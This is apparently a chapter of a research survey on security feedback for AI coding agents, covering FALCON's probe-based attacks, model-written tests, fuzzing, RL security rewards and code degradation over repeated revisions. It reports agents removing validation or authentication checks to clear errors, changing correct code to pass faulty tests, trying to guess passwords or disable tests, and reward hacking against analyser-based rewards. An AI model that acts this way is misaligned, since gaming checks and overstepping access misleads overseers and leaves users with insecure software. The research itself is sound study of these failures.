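All the SecTDD repair results used tests that somebody had checked beforehand. An agent in normal use rarely has checked tests, and tests that a model writes can mislead it. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) measured the effect of model-written tests on all 119 CWEval tasks. Its system looks up weaknesses that might apply to a task, then has the model write one functional and one security test before any code exists. The tests stay fixed while the model writes and repairs its program. The system keeps a revision only if it passes a test that the previous version failed and still passes every test that the previous version passed. The final program is then graded on CWEval's own tests.

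Across five models, the system kept 291 revisions. By CWEval's standard, 71 of them turned a failing program into one that was both working and secure, and 11 did the opposite. The other 209 passed more of the model's own tests but didn't change whether the program met that standard. With structured messages, SecTDD's checked tests led to 80 repairs, and no program that was already working and secure lost either property, although the tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

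Tests with wrong expected results caused many of the regressions. One task asks for the output of `ls -l`, the command that lists the contents of a folder. A test written by the model Gemma 4 required the folder's own name to appear in the list, which the command doesn't do. The original program was correct, but the model changed it to add a made-up entry with that name. In another case, a security test expected ten bytes of content from a buffer that held five. Le and colleagues found a similar problem when a model wrote security tests with expected results. Over five rounds of repair, the share of programs that passed those tests rose by 11.8 points, while the joint rate on hidden tests fell by 1.7 points.

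Even the successful repairs in Al Mamun and Uddin's experiment mostly fixed functional problems. Of the 71 programs that improved, 66 hadn't worked before, and 30 of the programs that became secure had initially failed to build. The models had read about likely weaknesses before writing the code, so fewer working programs started out vulnerable.

The experiment also included Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model than those in SecTDD. Its first programs usually passed the generated tests, and the system attempted repairs on only 73 of 590. Those repairs raised the joint rate from 89.4% to 92.1%. After them, 16 more programs worked, and five that had failed CWEval's security tests passed them.

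## Can automatically generated attacks supply the missing feedback?

When a project has no checked security tests, another option is to attack the agent's code automatically and show the agent any attack that works. FALCON, which Le and colleagues built to do this, raised the joint rate by about 25 percentage points on small tasks. In whole repositories, it raised the rate by only three to five points, and most of the working code was still vulnerable.

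### Fuzzing during code generation

*AutoSafeCoder*, an early attempt by Nunez, Jha and colleagues (2024), tested code with a fuzzer. It had three components, all using GPT-4o. The first wrote a Python program. The second checked the program for flaws and could send it back for revision up to four times. The third ran the program on generated inputs. GPT-4o proposed realistic starting values, which the fuzzer changed at random for 150 iterations, for example by shuffling the characters in a string or increasing a number. If the program crashed, the first component used the input and the error message to revise the code, and the fuzzer tried the same input again.

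Nunez and colleagues tested this on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python prompts that each target a known type of weakness. The fuzzer handled only 65 programs, partly because of missing libraries and permission problems. Sixty of these ran without crashing, and the system repaired the other five. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, flagged 59 of the programs that GPT-4o wrote alone and 44 of those from the full system. The fuzzer led to only five repairs, so it can't explain most of that drop. The system's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, was 87.8%, slightly below the 90.9% for GPT-4o alone.

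The fuzzer achieved little because crashes are a poor test of security in Python, where most attacks don't cause them. A fuzzer that checks only the exit code may also mistake a correct refusal for a failure, because a function that rejects a hostile input by raising an exception can exit with an error code.

### How FALCON attacks a program

A security test needs a hostile input and a statement of what a safe program should do with it. For the file server described earlier, the test has to request "../files-private/salaries.csv" and specify that the server should refuse. FALCON, which Le and colleagues published in October 2026, splits this work between an attacker model, which makes the request, and a separate verifier, which judges what happened.

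FALCON first lists the functions, methods and classes that the agent changed, leaving out test files. For each of these targets, the attacker reads the public task description and the agent's patch, then writes five to ten probes. A probe is a script that calls the target with a hostile input, or in a hostile environment, and prints what happens. The attacker's instructions forbid it from reading the project's tests or stating an expected result.

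A simplified probe for the file server might be:

```python
write("/srv/files-private/salaries.csv", "CANARY-7")
result = read_file("../files-private/salaries.csv")
print(result)
```

The text "CANARY-7" is a marker that makes a leak easy to recognise. If the server returns it, the server has read a file outside its permitted folder.

A bad probe could print the same marker without any fault in the server. It might open the salaries file itself, or replace `read_file` with an unsafe version of its own. FALCON therefore checks each probe against nine rules before running it, and rejects scripts that redefine the target, replace its module or print a marker they produced themselves. After the run, three more rules use the recorded function calls to confirm that the probe reached the target and that the target caused the suspicious event. On SusVibes, the benchmark of features in real Python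 repositories, the twelve rules rejected 11.39% of 24,515 probes, mostly after the run. Some of those probes would probably otherwise have led the agent to try to fix code that was already safe.

The system built by Iranmanesh and colleagues, which searches for new exploits against each patch, needed similar protection from both its attacking agent and its repairing agent. It reverses any change the attacking agent makes to the product's code, since that agent could otherwise create the flaw it reports. It also reverses any change the repairing agent makes to the saved exploits.

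FALCON runs each probe in a sandbox and records a trace, which includes the input, the return value, any errors and side effects, and the functions involved. It intercepts shell commands and network requests, so a trace can show that hostile text reached a command without the command ever running. The verifier then examines the trace in up to three stages. It first checks for a crash caused by a memory error or a sanitizer. If there was none, it applies 21 fixed detectors, each of which looks for evidence of a particular kind of attack:

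| Weakness | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|
| SQL injection | The hostile text is part of the query, not passed separately as data |
| Path traversal | The target reads, writes or returns a marked file outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | The input adds a line break or a forged entry to the log |
| Insecure file permissions | The target creates a file that other users can access |
| Authorisation bypass | A user whom the task describes as unauthorised gets protected data |

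If no detector finds anything, a few simple rules clear traces that contain no suspicious activity. A language model judges the rest from the trace and the task description, without access to the code.

FALCON labels the program insecure if it finds even one violation. The agent then gets the probe, the trace and the reason for the verdict, and revises its code. If at least one valid probe ran and none revealed a violation, FALCON labels the program secure. If no valid probe ran, it reports that it has no evidence. The loop runs for up to five rounds.

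This design removes the need to write an expected result for each attack, but it still needs rules. The authorisation detector works only if the task specifies who is unauthorised, and user requests often don't include this. The attacker's instructions also forbid probes that depend on the clock, so FALCON would probably miss a timing leak like the one in Django's password check.

### Judging an attack and finding one

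Le and colleagues measured the verifier's accuracy using inputs from CWEval's tests, for which they already knew the right verdict. They used code from three models and compared the verifier with CodeQL and with models that judged traces or source code directly.

| Method | Violations detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash check alone | 68.34% | 2.16% | 83.05% |
| Crash check and detectors | 97.38% | 2.33% | 97.54% |
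| Full verifier, with GPT-5 mini for unclear traces | 99.83% | 2.73% | 98.68% |
| GPT-5.2 judging every trace | 99.82% | 23.92% | 87.99% |
| GPT-5.2 judging source code | 71.95% | 50.43% | 61.16% |
| CodeQL analysing source code | 33.58% | 17.95% | 56.68% |

GPT-5.2 was right far more often when it judged traces than when it judged source code. To judge source code, it had to work out what the program might do with many possible inputs, whereas a trace shows what the program did with one. Some of its false alarms on source code may have been real flaws that CWEval doesn't test for, so the true difference could be smaller.

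Even with a trace, GPT-5.2 raised false alarms in almost a quarter of the safe cases. The fixed detectors were much more accurate and required no model calls. Using GPT-5.2 only for unclear traces cost about a seventh as much as having it judge every trace, and about a fourteenth as much as having it judge the source code.

The crash check's score is surprisingly high, since only 52 of CWEval's 119 tasks are in C or C++, where memory errors are common.

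These figures measure how well the verifier judges existing attacks, not how often FALCON's attacker would find them. Le and colleagues studied that separately by having models attack code that GPT-5.4 wrote for CWEval. The table gives the share of tasks in which the verifier flagged at least one probe.

| Probes requested per task | GPT-5.4 as attacker | GPT-OSS-20B as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17% | 14.29% |
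| 2 to 5 | 26.89% | 14.29% |
| 5 to 10 | 36.13% | 16.81% |
| 10 to 20 | 40.34% | 16.81% |

GPT-5.4's success rate was still rising at the largest budget, so the standard five to ten probes miss some attacks. The small model gained almost nothing from more probes. Telling GPT-5.4 which weakness to look for didn't help (26.05% success with two to five probes), and naming the wrong weakness reduced its success to 16.81%. These rates don't measure the proportion of all vulnerabilities that the attacker found, because the total is unknown and CWEval tests for only some of them.

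Agents have become much better at attacking flaws described to them. In July 2025, *FaultLine* (2025) produced working exploits for 16 of 100 known vulnerabilities in Java, C and C++ projects, while a general coding agent produced them for nine. By October 2026, the agent in Iranmanesh and colleagues' system had produced working exploits for 99 of 101 vulnerabilities, although this was a different set. The task can still be hard when the flaw is in a library and the attack has to go through an application that uses it. In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software*, Kanchi, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex the vulnerable library function, the route to it through the application and an example exploit. Of the 152 tests Codex wrote, 84 showed a working attack.

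FALCON's attacker has a harder task than any of these agents because it gets no description of a flaw, and the code may not contain a flaw at all.

### Four kinds of feedback on the same tasks

Le and colleagues compared FALCON with three other sources of security feedback: CodeQL, a model that read the source code, and complete security tests, with expected results, written by the attacker. GPT-5.4 mini wrote programs for all 119 CWEval tasks and revised them over five rounds, counting its original attempt as the first. The researchers graded the programs with CWEval's own tests, which stayed hidden throughout.

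The second column shows the increase in the share of programs that each method classified as secure. The last two columns show the joint rate on the hidden tests.

| Feedback | Progress by its own measure | Joint rate before | Joint rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 33.3 points | 61.34% | 86.55% |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 61.3% | 68.1% |
| Model judging source code | 16.0 points | 60.5% | 60.5% |
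| Attacker-written tests | 11.8 points | 61.3% | 59.7% |

With FALCON, the number of working and secure programs rose from 73 to 103, and the first revision accounted for 24 of the extra 30. With CodeQL, it rose from 73 to 81.

The other two methods showed substantial progress by their own measures but not on CWEval's hidden tests. The model judge rated 19 more programs secure at the end than at the start, but 72 programs passed the hidden tests both before and after. Six more Python programs passed, while four fewer C++ programs and two fewer Go programs did. The 1.7-point fall with attacker-written tests amounts to two programs and may be chance. The more important result is that 14 additional programs passed those tests without any real improvement on the hidden ones.

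FALCON improved more than one model. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano rose from 52.9% to 77.3% on CWEval, and the full GPT-5.4 gained 25 points. On SecCodeBench-V2, which has 98 tasks in five languages and mostly draws on real vulnerabilities, the three models gained between 22.5 and 24.0 points. Gains on this benchmark varied by language, and GPT-5.4 mini gained 42 points in Python but less than two in C++.

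### How code can satisfy a check and stay unsafe

A repair loop keeps changing a program until the check finds no fault, so if the check is unreliable, the loop can end with a program that is still vulnerable. This is a form of over-optimisation, in which a proxy measure keeps improving after progress towards the real goal has stopped or reversed.

A judge's random errors can make programs seem to become more secure even when they don't. If a judge detects 72% of vulnerable programs, as GPT-5.2 did when it read source code, and its errors are independent from one round to the next, it has a 0.72⁵, or about 19%, chance of flagging the same vulnerable program in all five rounds. The other 81% of vulnerable programs would pass at least once, even if their code never changed. A real judge is likely to repeat its errors on the same code, so the effect would be smaller, but the reported share of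 secure programs would still rise.

False alarms cause a different problem by making the agent change code that was already safe. GPT-5.2 flagged about half of the safe cases when it read source code. If the model judge in the repair experiment was similarly unreliable, that could explain why some C++ and Go programs got worse as Python programs improved. A test with a wrong expected result has the same effect. Al Mamun and Uddin's system changed a correct program to pass such a test.

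CodeQL's weakness seems to have been missing too many violations. It detected only a third of them in the accuracy experiment, so it would have given no useful warning for many vulnerable programs. The real gain with CodeQL was slightly larger than the progress it reported, and those five rounds showed no sign of over-optimisation.

Even a genuine exploit can lead to a poor fix if it is the only check. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, asked models to repair 112 historical bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. They then ran the known exploit and the tests the developers had added with the official fix. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the exploit in 90.2% of cases, but 32.7% of those patches failed the developers' tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, the proportion was 43.7%.

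In one case, PHP's `range` function crashed when given the number 9.9 and an empty list. A patch could stop the crash by rejecting any input that isn't a number or string of the expected type, but `range` is supposed to accept a number together with a string such as "0". The official fix still allowed this combination, while a more defensive patch raised an error. Both patches stopped the exploit and passed the project's existing tests.

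The same study tested adding the exploit's source code to the agent's prompt. For the 62 Go bugs, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Most of the extra patches therefore stopped the exploit but failed the developers' tests. *CodeMechanic* (2026) found a similar gap in a manual audit of its own patches. Of 51 that stopped the known exploit, 17 broke intended behaviour.

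FALCON reduces this risk by writing new probes in each round, so a patch that blocks only one input may fail against the next. Iranmanesh and colleagues' search works similarly. In most runs, it found no further exploit after the agent had blocked the first. When it did find one, each later round produced another exploit for 37% to 53% of the programs still under attack.

The extra attacks helped most with flaws that the project's maintainers had missed. For 40 of the vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues had written hidden exploits that still worked after the official fix. On average, an agent working only from the description blocked 42.1% of these exploits, and one working from a single exploit blocked 47.1%. With the continued search, the average rose to 62.5%.

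### Why the gain is smaller in whole repositories

On SusVibes, FALCON checked each patch before the agent submitted it. The table shows results averaged over three harnesses (SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code). Each cell gives the functional rate, the joint rate and, in brackets, the share of working code that is secure.

| Model | Without FALCON | With FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1% / 12.4% (28%) | 46.6% / 17.2% (37%) |
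| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% / 20.3% (29%) | 71.0% / 25.3% (36%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% / 19.0% (30%) | 63.6% / 22.2% (35%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.9% / 20.8% (25%) | 82.6% / 24.9% (30%) |

All four models improved, and the share of working solutions that were secure rose by five to nine percentage points, so the benefit didn't come only from more working code. But around two-thirds of the working solutions still failed the security tests. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, went from 53 to 61 solutions that were both working and secure, while its working but vulnerable solutions fell from 120 to 113.

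The four gains are only slightly larger than the two or three points of uncertainty that Compagna estimated for scores on this benchmark. They are more convincing together, because each is an average over three harnesses and all four are in the same direction.

The attacker has much more to search in a repository than in a CWEval solution, which has about ten lines and can usually be attacked with a single call to one function. The reference solutions in SusVibes change more than 170 lines. A flaw there may appear only after a user has logged in, changed a setting and returned with an old cookie. FALCON's instructions call for probes that cover such sequences, but the attacker has to work out which sequence matters and set it up correctly.

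A shortage of valid probes doesn't seem to be the cause. Le and colleagues counted the valid probes run in six combinations of harness and model, and found an average of about 19 per task. The probes evidently missed many of the flaws, or exposed them without leading to a successful repair.

Verification is also harder in a repository. The 21 detectors cover 33 types of weakness, which matches CWEval's 31 types well but not the nearly 80 in SusVibes. Le and colleagues wrote the detectors from the public CWE descriptions without using CWEval's tests, so the match doesn't mean they fitted the detectors to that benchmark. In a repository, more cases must fall to the model judge, and the high accuracy figures come from CWEval.

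Part of the difference may come from the grading. SusVibes tests only for the flaw behind each task, so if FALCON finds a different flaw and the agent fixes it, the fix makes the code safer without raising the score. The improvement in real security could be larger than three to five points, though we can't tell from these results by how much.

### Did the baselines have equal computing budgets?

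Every method in the comparison of four kinds of feedback had the same number of rounds, but the amount of computation differed. CodeQL needs no model calls, while FALCON's attacker writes up to ten probes for every target, and the model judge may have to read some of the traces. But the extra attempts can't explain FALCON's 25-point gain, because the model judge and the attacker-written tests allowed the same number of attempts and produced no improvement.

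FALCON has a clearer advantage in the SusVibes comparison. The ordinary agent submitted its patch once it finished, while the agent with FALCON could get up to five checks and repair its code after each violation. Le and colleagues report no baseline that uses the same amount of computation in another way, such as repeated self-review or several independent attempts, so some of the gain of three to five points may come from extra work on the code. The functional rate rose by only 0.7 to 2.5 points, which suggests the agent wasn't simply getting better at the task in general, but a baseline with equal computation would be a much better test.

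Comparisons with stronger models have the same problem. GPT-5.4 nano with FALCON did better on CWEval than Claude Opus 4.8, which had only one attempt. The result shows that a small model with good feedback can beat a large one without it, but Claude Opus 4.8 might improve just as much with the same help.

Iranmanesh and colleagues report that their full search cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for a patch written from the description alone. For the same money, a developer could generate four such patches, but choosing the best one would require a security check, so the cheaper method can't simply replace the attacks.

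### Attacks as training rewards

Feedback can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for each task, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes programs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training repeats this thousands of times, so the model has many more chances to exploit a flaw in the scoring rule than an agent has in five rounds of repair.

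Le and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 655 Python tasks. The reward for a program was

r = 0.5 × r_func + 0.5 × r_sec

where r_func is the proportion of functional tests that the program passes and r_sec is a security score. Only the security score differed between conditions.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes REAL, which scores security in a rival way. It uses a static analyser to look for routes by which unchecked input could reach a dangerous operation. A program scores one if the analyser finds no flaw and zero otherwise. When Yao and colleagues first rewarded only a clean report, with no credit for function, the model learned to write empty programs and comments. They then added functional tests to the reward but still graded the security of the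 finished models with their own analyser, so a model that had learned to avoid its warnings would have looked secure.

The other rival was the learned score in *SecCodePRM* by Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026). They used labels from static analysers and human experts to train a model that rates each block of a program as it is written. A block's score is its estimated probability of being safe minus its estimated probability of being vulnerable. The overall score gives more weight to the riskiest blocks.

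For the FALCON reward, Le and colleagues used only the crash check and the fixed detectors, to avoid penalising safe code because of a model judge's false alarm. A program scored zero if any of these checks found a violation and one otherwise, even if no valid probe ran. To save computation, they had another model, Qwen3-8B, write the probes once before training and reused them throughout.

The table shows the joint rate on 164 tasks not used in training. The benchmark's own functional and security tests graded the programs, and each condition had three training runs.

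| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| REAL | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

Every model's training reward rose steadily. For the 3B model trained with REAL or SecCodePRM, however, the joint rate on the independent hidden tests eventually fell while the reward kept rising. This divergence is stronger evidence of over-optimisation than the repair experiment provides.

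Averaging REAL with SecCodePRM didn't help, but combining either one with FALCON did. This may be because REAL and SecCodePRM miss some of the same flaws, since static analysers supplied part of SecCodePRM's training labels. FALCON scores what the program did when it ran, so code that looks safe to an analyser can still lose the reward. REAL and SecCodePRM can also detect risky patterns that none of FALCON's fixed probes trigger.

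The FALCON reward gives a program full marks for security even if the probes fail to reach the relevant code, and a model could learn to block only the particular inputs in a fixed set of probes. The functional tests discourage the crudest ways of avoiding the probes, such as leaving out the function, but they wouldn't prevent a model from blocking only those inputs. Le and colleagues propose generating new probes periodically during training, as FALCON already does in each round of repair.

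## When does more feedback make code worse?

FALCON's repeated attacks made code more secure over five rounds, but other researchers have found that code becomes less secure as a model keeps revising it. In the clearest of these experiments, the model got only its own code and a request to improve it, with no feedback. The evidence that execution feedback itself does harm is weaker. An agent can make a failing test pass by removing the security check that causes the failure, but most published accounts of this are anecdotes. Later repair rounds also achieve less than early ones and sometimes undo earlier repairs.

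### Rewriting without an outside check

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs for tasks such as checking login tokens and building database queries. Static analysers and expert reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in them. GPT-4o then rewrote each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of prompt, producing 400 versions. One kind asked for speed or lower memory use, one for new features, one for better security, and one for better code in general.

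In each round, GPT-4o received its previous version of the code and a request. It saw no compiler errors, test results or analyser warnings, so this was repeated prompting rather than execution feedback. The researchers counted vulnerabilities after each round using three static analysers and a manual review. They found an average of 2.1 per program in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three.

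| Request | Distinct vulnerabilities | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Speed or memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Better" code | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Some of the changes removed protections that the original code had. When asked to make code faster, GPT-4o deleted the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round. When asked for better code, it simplified a database query in the second round and removed the parameters that kept a user's text separate from the command. By the fourth round, it was building queries by joining strings. When asked for better security, it often replaced calls to standard cryptographic libraries with its own code.

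This design could hardly have shown an improvement, because the programs began with no known vulnerabilities. Ten rounds of new features also add a lot of code, and Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerability counts rose with the code's complexity (r = 0.64). A person adding the same features might also have introduced flaws, but the experiment didn't test this. The requests for better security are stronger evidence because they didn't call for new features. The code became more secure overall in 27% of those rounds, mostly in the first three, but new and subtler flaws in later rounds outweighed these gains.

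Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar experiment on 24 Python and Java programs, again with GPT-4o, ten rounds and four kinds of request. They called each series of ten rewrites a chain and ran 96 of them. If V(P) is the number of vulnerabilities that the static analyser Semgrep reports in program P, the degradation rate is

DR = (number of chains with V(P₁₀) > V(P₀)) / (number of chains)

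where P₀ is the original program and P₁₀ the version after ten rounds. The rate was 43.7% overall. It was highest for feature requests, at 52.8%, and lowest for prompts that asked for security hardening, at 28.6%. The breakdown is hard to reconcile with the design, since four kinds of request would give 24 chains each and 28.6% of 24 isn't a whole number. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution.

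The degradation rate also ignores every chain that improved. If rewriting moved the count up and down at random, many chains would count as degraded while the average stayed the same. A follow-up with three other models, which counted only critical and high-severity findings, gives both figures:

| Model | Chains that got worse | Average change in serious findings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 per program |
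| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 |

By this measure, ten rounds of unguided rewriting barely changed the average program, and DeepSeek-V3's programs improved slightly. Repeated prompting can introduce flaws, but it doesn't always make code steadily worse. However, these counts come from Semgrep, which can miss the removal of a defence.

### Removing a check to make something work

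Static analysers mostly look for known dangerous patterns, and deleting a security check may not create one. Chen, Bian and colleagues confirmed three such cases by hand. Asked to simplify a program, the model deleted a function called `validate_user_input`. The database queries were still parameterised, so the program probably still resisted SQL injection, but it had lost a second layer of protection. Asked to improve performance, the model replaced specific error handling with an empty block that hid every error. Asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that skipped the permission checks. In all three cases the model was responding to a user's request, and no test had failed.

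A failing functional test can create the same conflict. Suppose a test uploads a photo using a login token saved months ago, and the server rejects the token as expired. The agent could give the test a fresh token or delete the expiry check, and the test would pass either way. A security test that checks whether the server refuses expired tokens would catch the deletion, but many projects don't have one.

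Deng and colleagues traced 100 flaws to fixes that weakened or bypassed a security control. This is the closest thing to a count of the problem, and it shows that the problem reaches finished software. The count doesn't separate fixes for failing tests from fixes for other visible errors, and it doesn't show how often agents left a control in place when it conflicted with a fix.

Two other accounts describe how agents make code worse but don't say how often it happens. *Vibe Coding Has a Hangover*, a newsletter article, says Columbia University researchers observed agents removing validation checks, relaxing database policies and disabling authentication to clear runtime errors. *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), from Columbia's DAPLab, describes building more than 15 applications with five coding tools. The researchers report that agents prioritize code that runs over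 code that is correct, often ignore safety checks, and suppress errors instead of reporting them.

Controlled experiments have measured related behaviour in the commands agents run, rather than in the code they deliver. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fetch a file from a web address that returned an ordinary "not found" error. With GPT-5 in one harness, the agent weakened the security of its own web connection in 37 of 120 runs, compared with three of 120 for the same model in OpenAI's Codex. The difference suggests that the harness matters as well as the model. The results don't show that an agent would write the same weakness into a product.

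Agents sometimes tamper with the tests instead of fixing the code. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models repair tasks that a fault in the environment had made impossible, such as a source folder the agent couldn't edit. After finding enough evidence to know they needed outside help, agents tried to do things like guess passwords or disable existing tests in 3.89% of runs. The figure fell to 0.68% when agents had a tool for asking a person for help. Agents seem less likely to take such steps when they have an acceptable way to stop, though the experiment didn't include security checks in the product itself.

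There is also some evidence that agents protect security under pressure. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models a standing rule and then 12 coding requests, with comments in the code containing arguments for breaking the rule. The models mostly kept rules that favoured security. GPT-5 mini also broke a rule that favoured speed over security. It was told to save time by trusting a stored login, but by the ninth request it was checking the login again in every run. However, Grok Code Fast 1 gave way on privacy. Comments also put a different kind of pressure on an agent than a failing test does, because the agent can ignore a comment and still finish its task.

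*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) classifies 170 vulnerable programs that passed functional checks, all written with GPT-4o mini in seven harnesses. The agent left out a necessary defence in 82 programs, wrote an inadequate one in 36, and introduced a new vulnerability, such as a hard-coded password, in 52. None of the paper's ten detailed categories is the deletion of a working security check to pass a test, but the tasks started from insecure code, so the agents often had no such check to delete.

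Telling the agent what to preserve may not be enough. In He, Wang and colleagues' *SWE-Gate* (2026), four models received bug reports, each with an extra requirement based on a real code review, such as keeping an interface compatible with older programs. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke the extra requirement. The requirements weren't specifically about security, but the results show that an agent can pass a visible test while violating a written instruction that the test doesn't cover.

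### Too many rounds

Feedback about security usually helps most in the first round. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) tested five open models, with 8 to 34 billion parameters, on 1,404 tasks in eight programming languages. In Reflexion, a model revises its work using a record of its earlier attempts and their faults. Here, the record contained the model's past programs and the CWE types that a static analyser had flagged. This wasn't execution feedback either, but the models did get an outside signal about security, unlike GPT-4o in the degradation studies.

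| Round | Programs with no flagged weakness | Gain over previous round |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 70.74% | |
| First revision | 76.74% | 6.00 points |
| Second revision | 78.40% | 1.66 points |
| Third revision | 79.43% | 1.03 points |

A repair is a program that goes from flagged to clean, and a regression is the reverse. Net gain is repairs minus regressions, as a share of all programs. By the third revision, regressions had risen to about 1–2% of programs and the net gain was about one point, which implies that about 2–3% of programs were repaired. The code was still improving on average, but regressions offset roughly half to two-thirds of the repairs.

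Regressions were possible only because the models also rewrote programs that the analyser had already cleared. A loop can avoid this by leaving a program alone once it passes, as Liang and colleagues' loop did. Datta and colleagues similarly recommend one revision by default, with further rounds only for programs that still have warnings, and stopping when the number of regressions approaches the number of repairs.

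Their results may overstate the improvement because the same analyser guided the revisions and graded them, and the researchers didn't test whether the code worked. They counted incomplete programs and plain text as insecure, but a complete program that no longer did its job could still count as secure.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, found a similar slowdown when models repaired ordinary bugs. They had 18 models write short Python programs from the HumanEval benchmark and revise them up to five times. They modelled the effectiveness of attempt t as

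E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

where E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, which is about 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46) and half an attempt for GPT-3.5 Turbo (λ = 1.33). Most models lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem in about two attempts, too few to fit a curve.

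Part of this decline is unavoidable. The model fixes the easiest bugs first, so later rounds would repair fewer even if it worked equally well throughout. But Adnan and Kuhn also found that starting again could help. In a second experiment, they cleared the conversation partway through and gave the model only the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from 84.1% to 92.1%. Some models had apparently become stuck on a bad approach. Restarting too early slightly reduced the score for two other models.

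These results show that the gains fade, but not that the code gets worse, and they don't cover security. A fresh start discards any security defences the model added in earlier rounds, a loss that HumanEval can't measure.

### Why do some studies find improvement and others decline?

The experiments differ in feedback, task and measure. The table also includes FALCON's result on CWEval because, among those compared here, only Le and colleagues gave the model evidence from running its code.

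| Study | What the model got each round | Starting code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukla and colleagues | A general request | No known flaws | 2.1 flaws per program early, 6.2 late |
| Chen, Bian and colleagues, GPT-4o | A general request | Programs with defences in place | 43.7% of chains worse after ten rounds |
| Datta and colleagues | Types of weakness found | 29% flagged as insecure | Clean programs rose from 71% to 79% |
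| Le and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini | An attack that worked | 61% working and secure | Working and secure programs rose to 87% |

The feedback is probably the most important difference. A warning or a successful attack gives the model a particular fault to fix, and the next check can show whether the fault is gone. A request to make the code better doesn't identify a fault or provide a way to check the fix. Having the model criticise its own code didn't make up for this in Chen, Bian and colleagues' tests on GPT-5-Nano, where Semgrep found more serious vulnerabilities at the end of 11.5% of chains both with and without self-criticism.

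The starting point matters too, because code with no known flaws can only stay the same or get worse, while programs with many flagged weaknesses have room to improve. The requests also differed. Most prompts in the degradation studies asked for speed, features or general improvement, whereas Datta and colleagues always asked for minimal changes that would remove the weaknesses and keep the program's function.

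Shukla and colleagues counted every vulnerability, while Datta and colleagues classified each program as simply secure or insecure. A revision that takes a program from one flaw to three therefore counts as a decline in security only under the first measure. The degradation studies also ran ten rounds, while the Reflexion study ran three. The results are closer over the first three rounds, because most of the improvements from Shukla and colleagues' security prompts occurred then.

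None of this shows that execution feedback makes code less secure. The comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's code was less secure in a full harness came closer to a direct test, but its two conditions used different prompts. Feedback with wrong verdicts can mislead a repair loop, as the experiments with faulty generated tests showed. The degradation studies point to a different problem, which is that a revision can remove a defence when nothing checks that it is still there.

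### Rejecting revisions that remove a defence

Chen, Bian and colleagues built SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, which adds that check. CEGIS stands for counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, an older method in which a generator proposes a program and a verifier returns an input on which the program fails. SCAFFOLD-CEGIS keeps this loop but replaces the formal verifier with practical checks.

Before each revision, the system searches the code for defences and records them as constraints, which the researchers call anchors. It looks for functions with names such as `validate_` or `sanitize_`, and for patterns such as a line that raises a permission error. It also traces backwards from dangerous operations, such as running a database query, to find any function that checks the input first, which can find checks with unusual names. Some anchors are general rules, for example that every database query must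 use parameters.

A model then writes the revision, and the system accepts it only if it meets four conditions:

1. The program passes its tests.
2. Semgrep finds no new vulnerabilities.
3. The change stays within a size limit.
4. The most important anchors are still intact.

If the revision fails, the model gets a description of the problem and tries again. When the model runs out of attempts, the system returns to the last accepted version. The system also turns repeated failures into general advice for later rounds, such as a reminder not to delete validation functions.

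Chen, Bian and colleagues compared this system with simpler ones, using GPT-5-Nano. The second column below shows the share of chains that ended with more serious Semgrep findings. The third column is based on a review by Claude Opus 4.5, which read the code before and after the ten rounds and counted security problems that an analyser might not detect, such as missing defences.

| Method | Worse by Semgrep | Worse by model review |
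|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Model criticises its own code | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Accept only if tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Accept only if Semgrep finds nothing new | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and Semgrep together | 0% | 12.5% |
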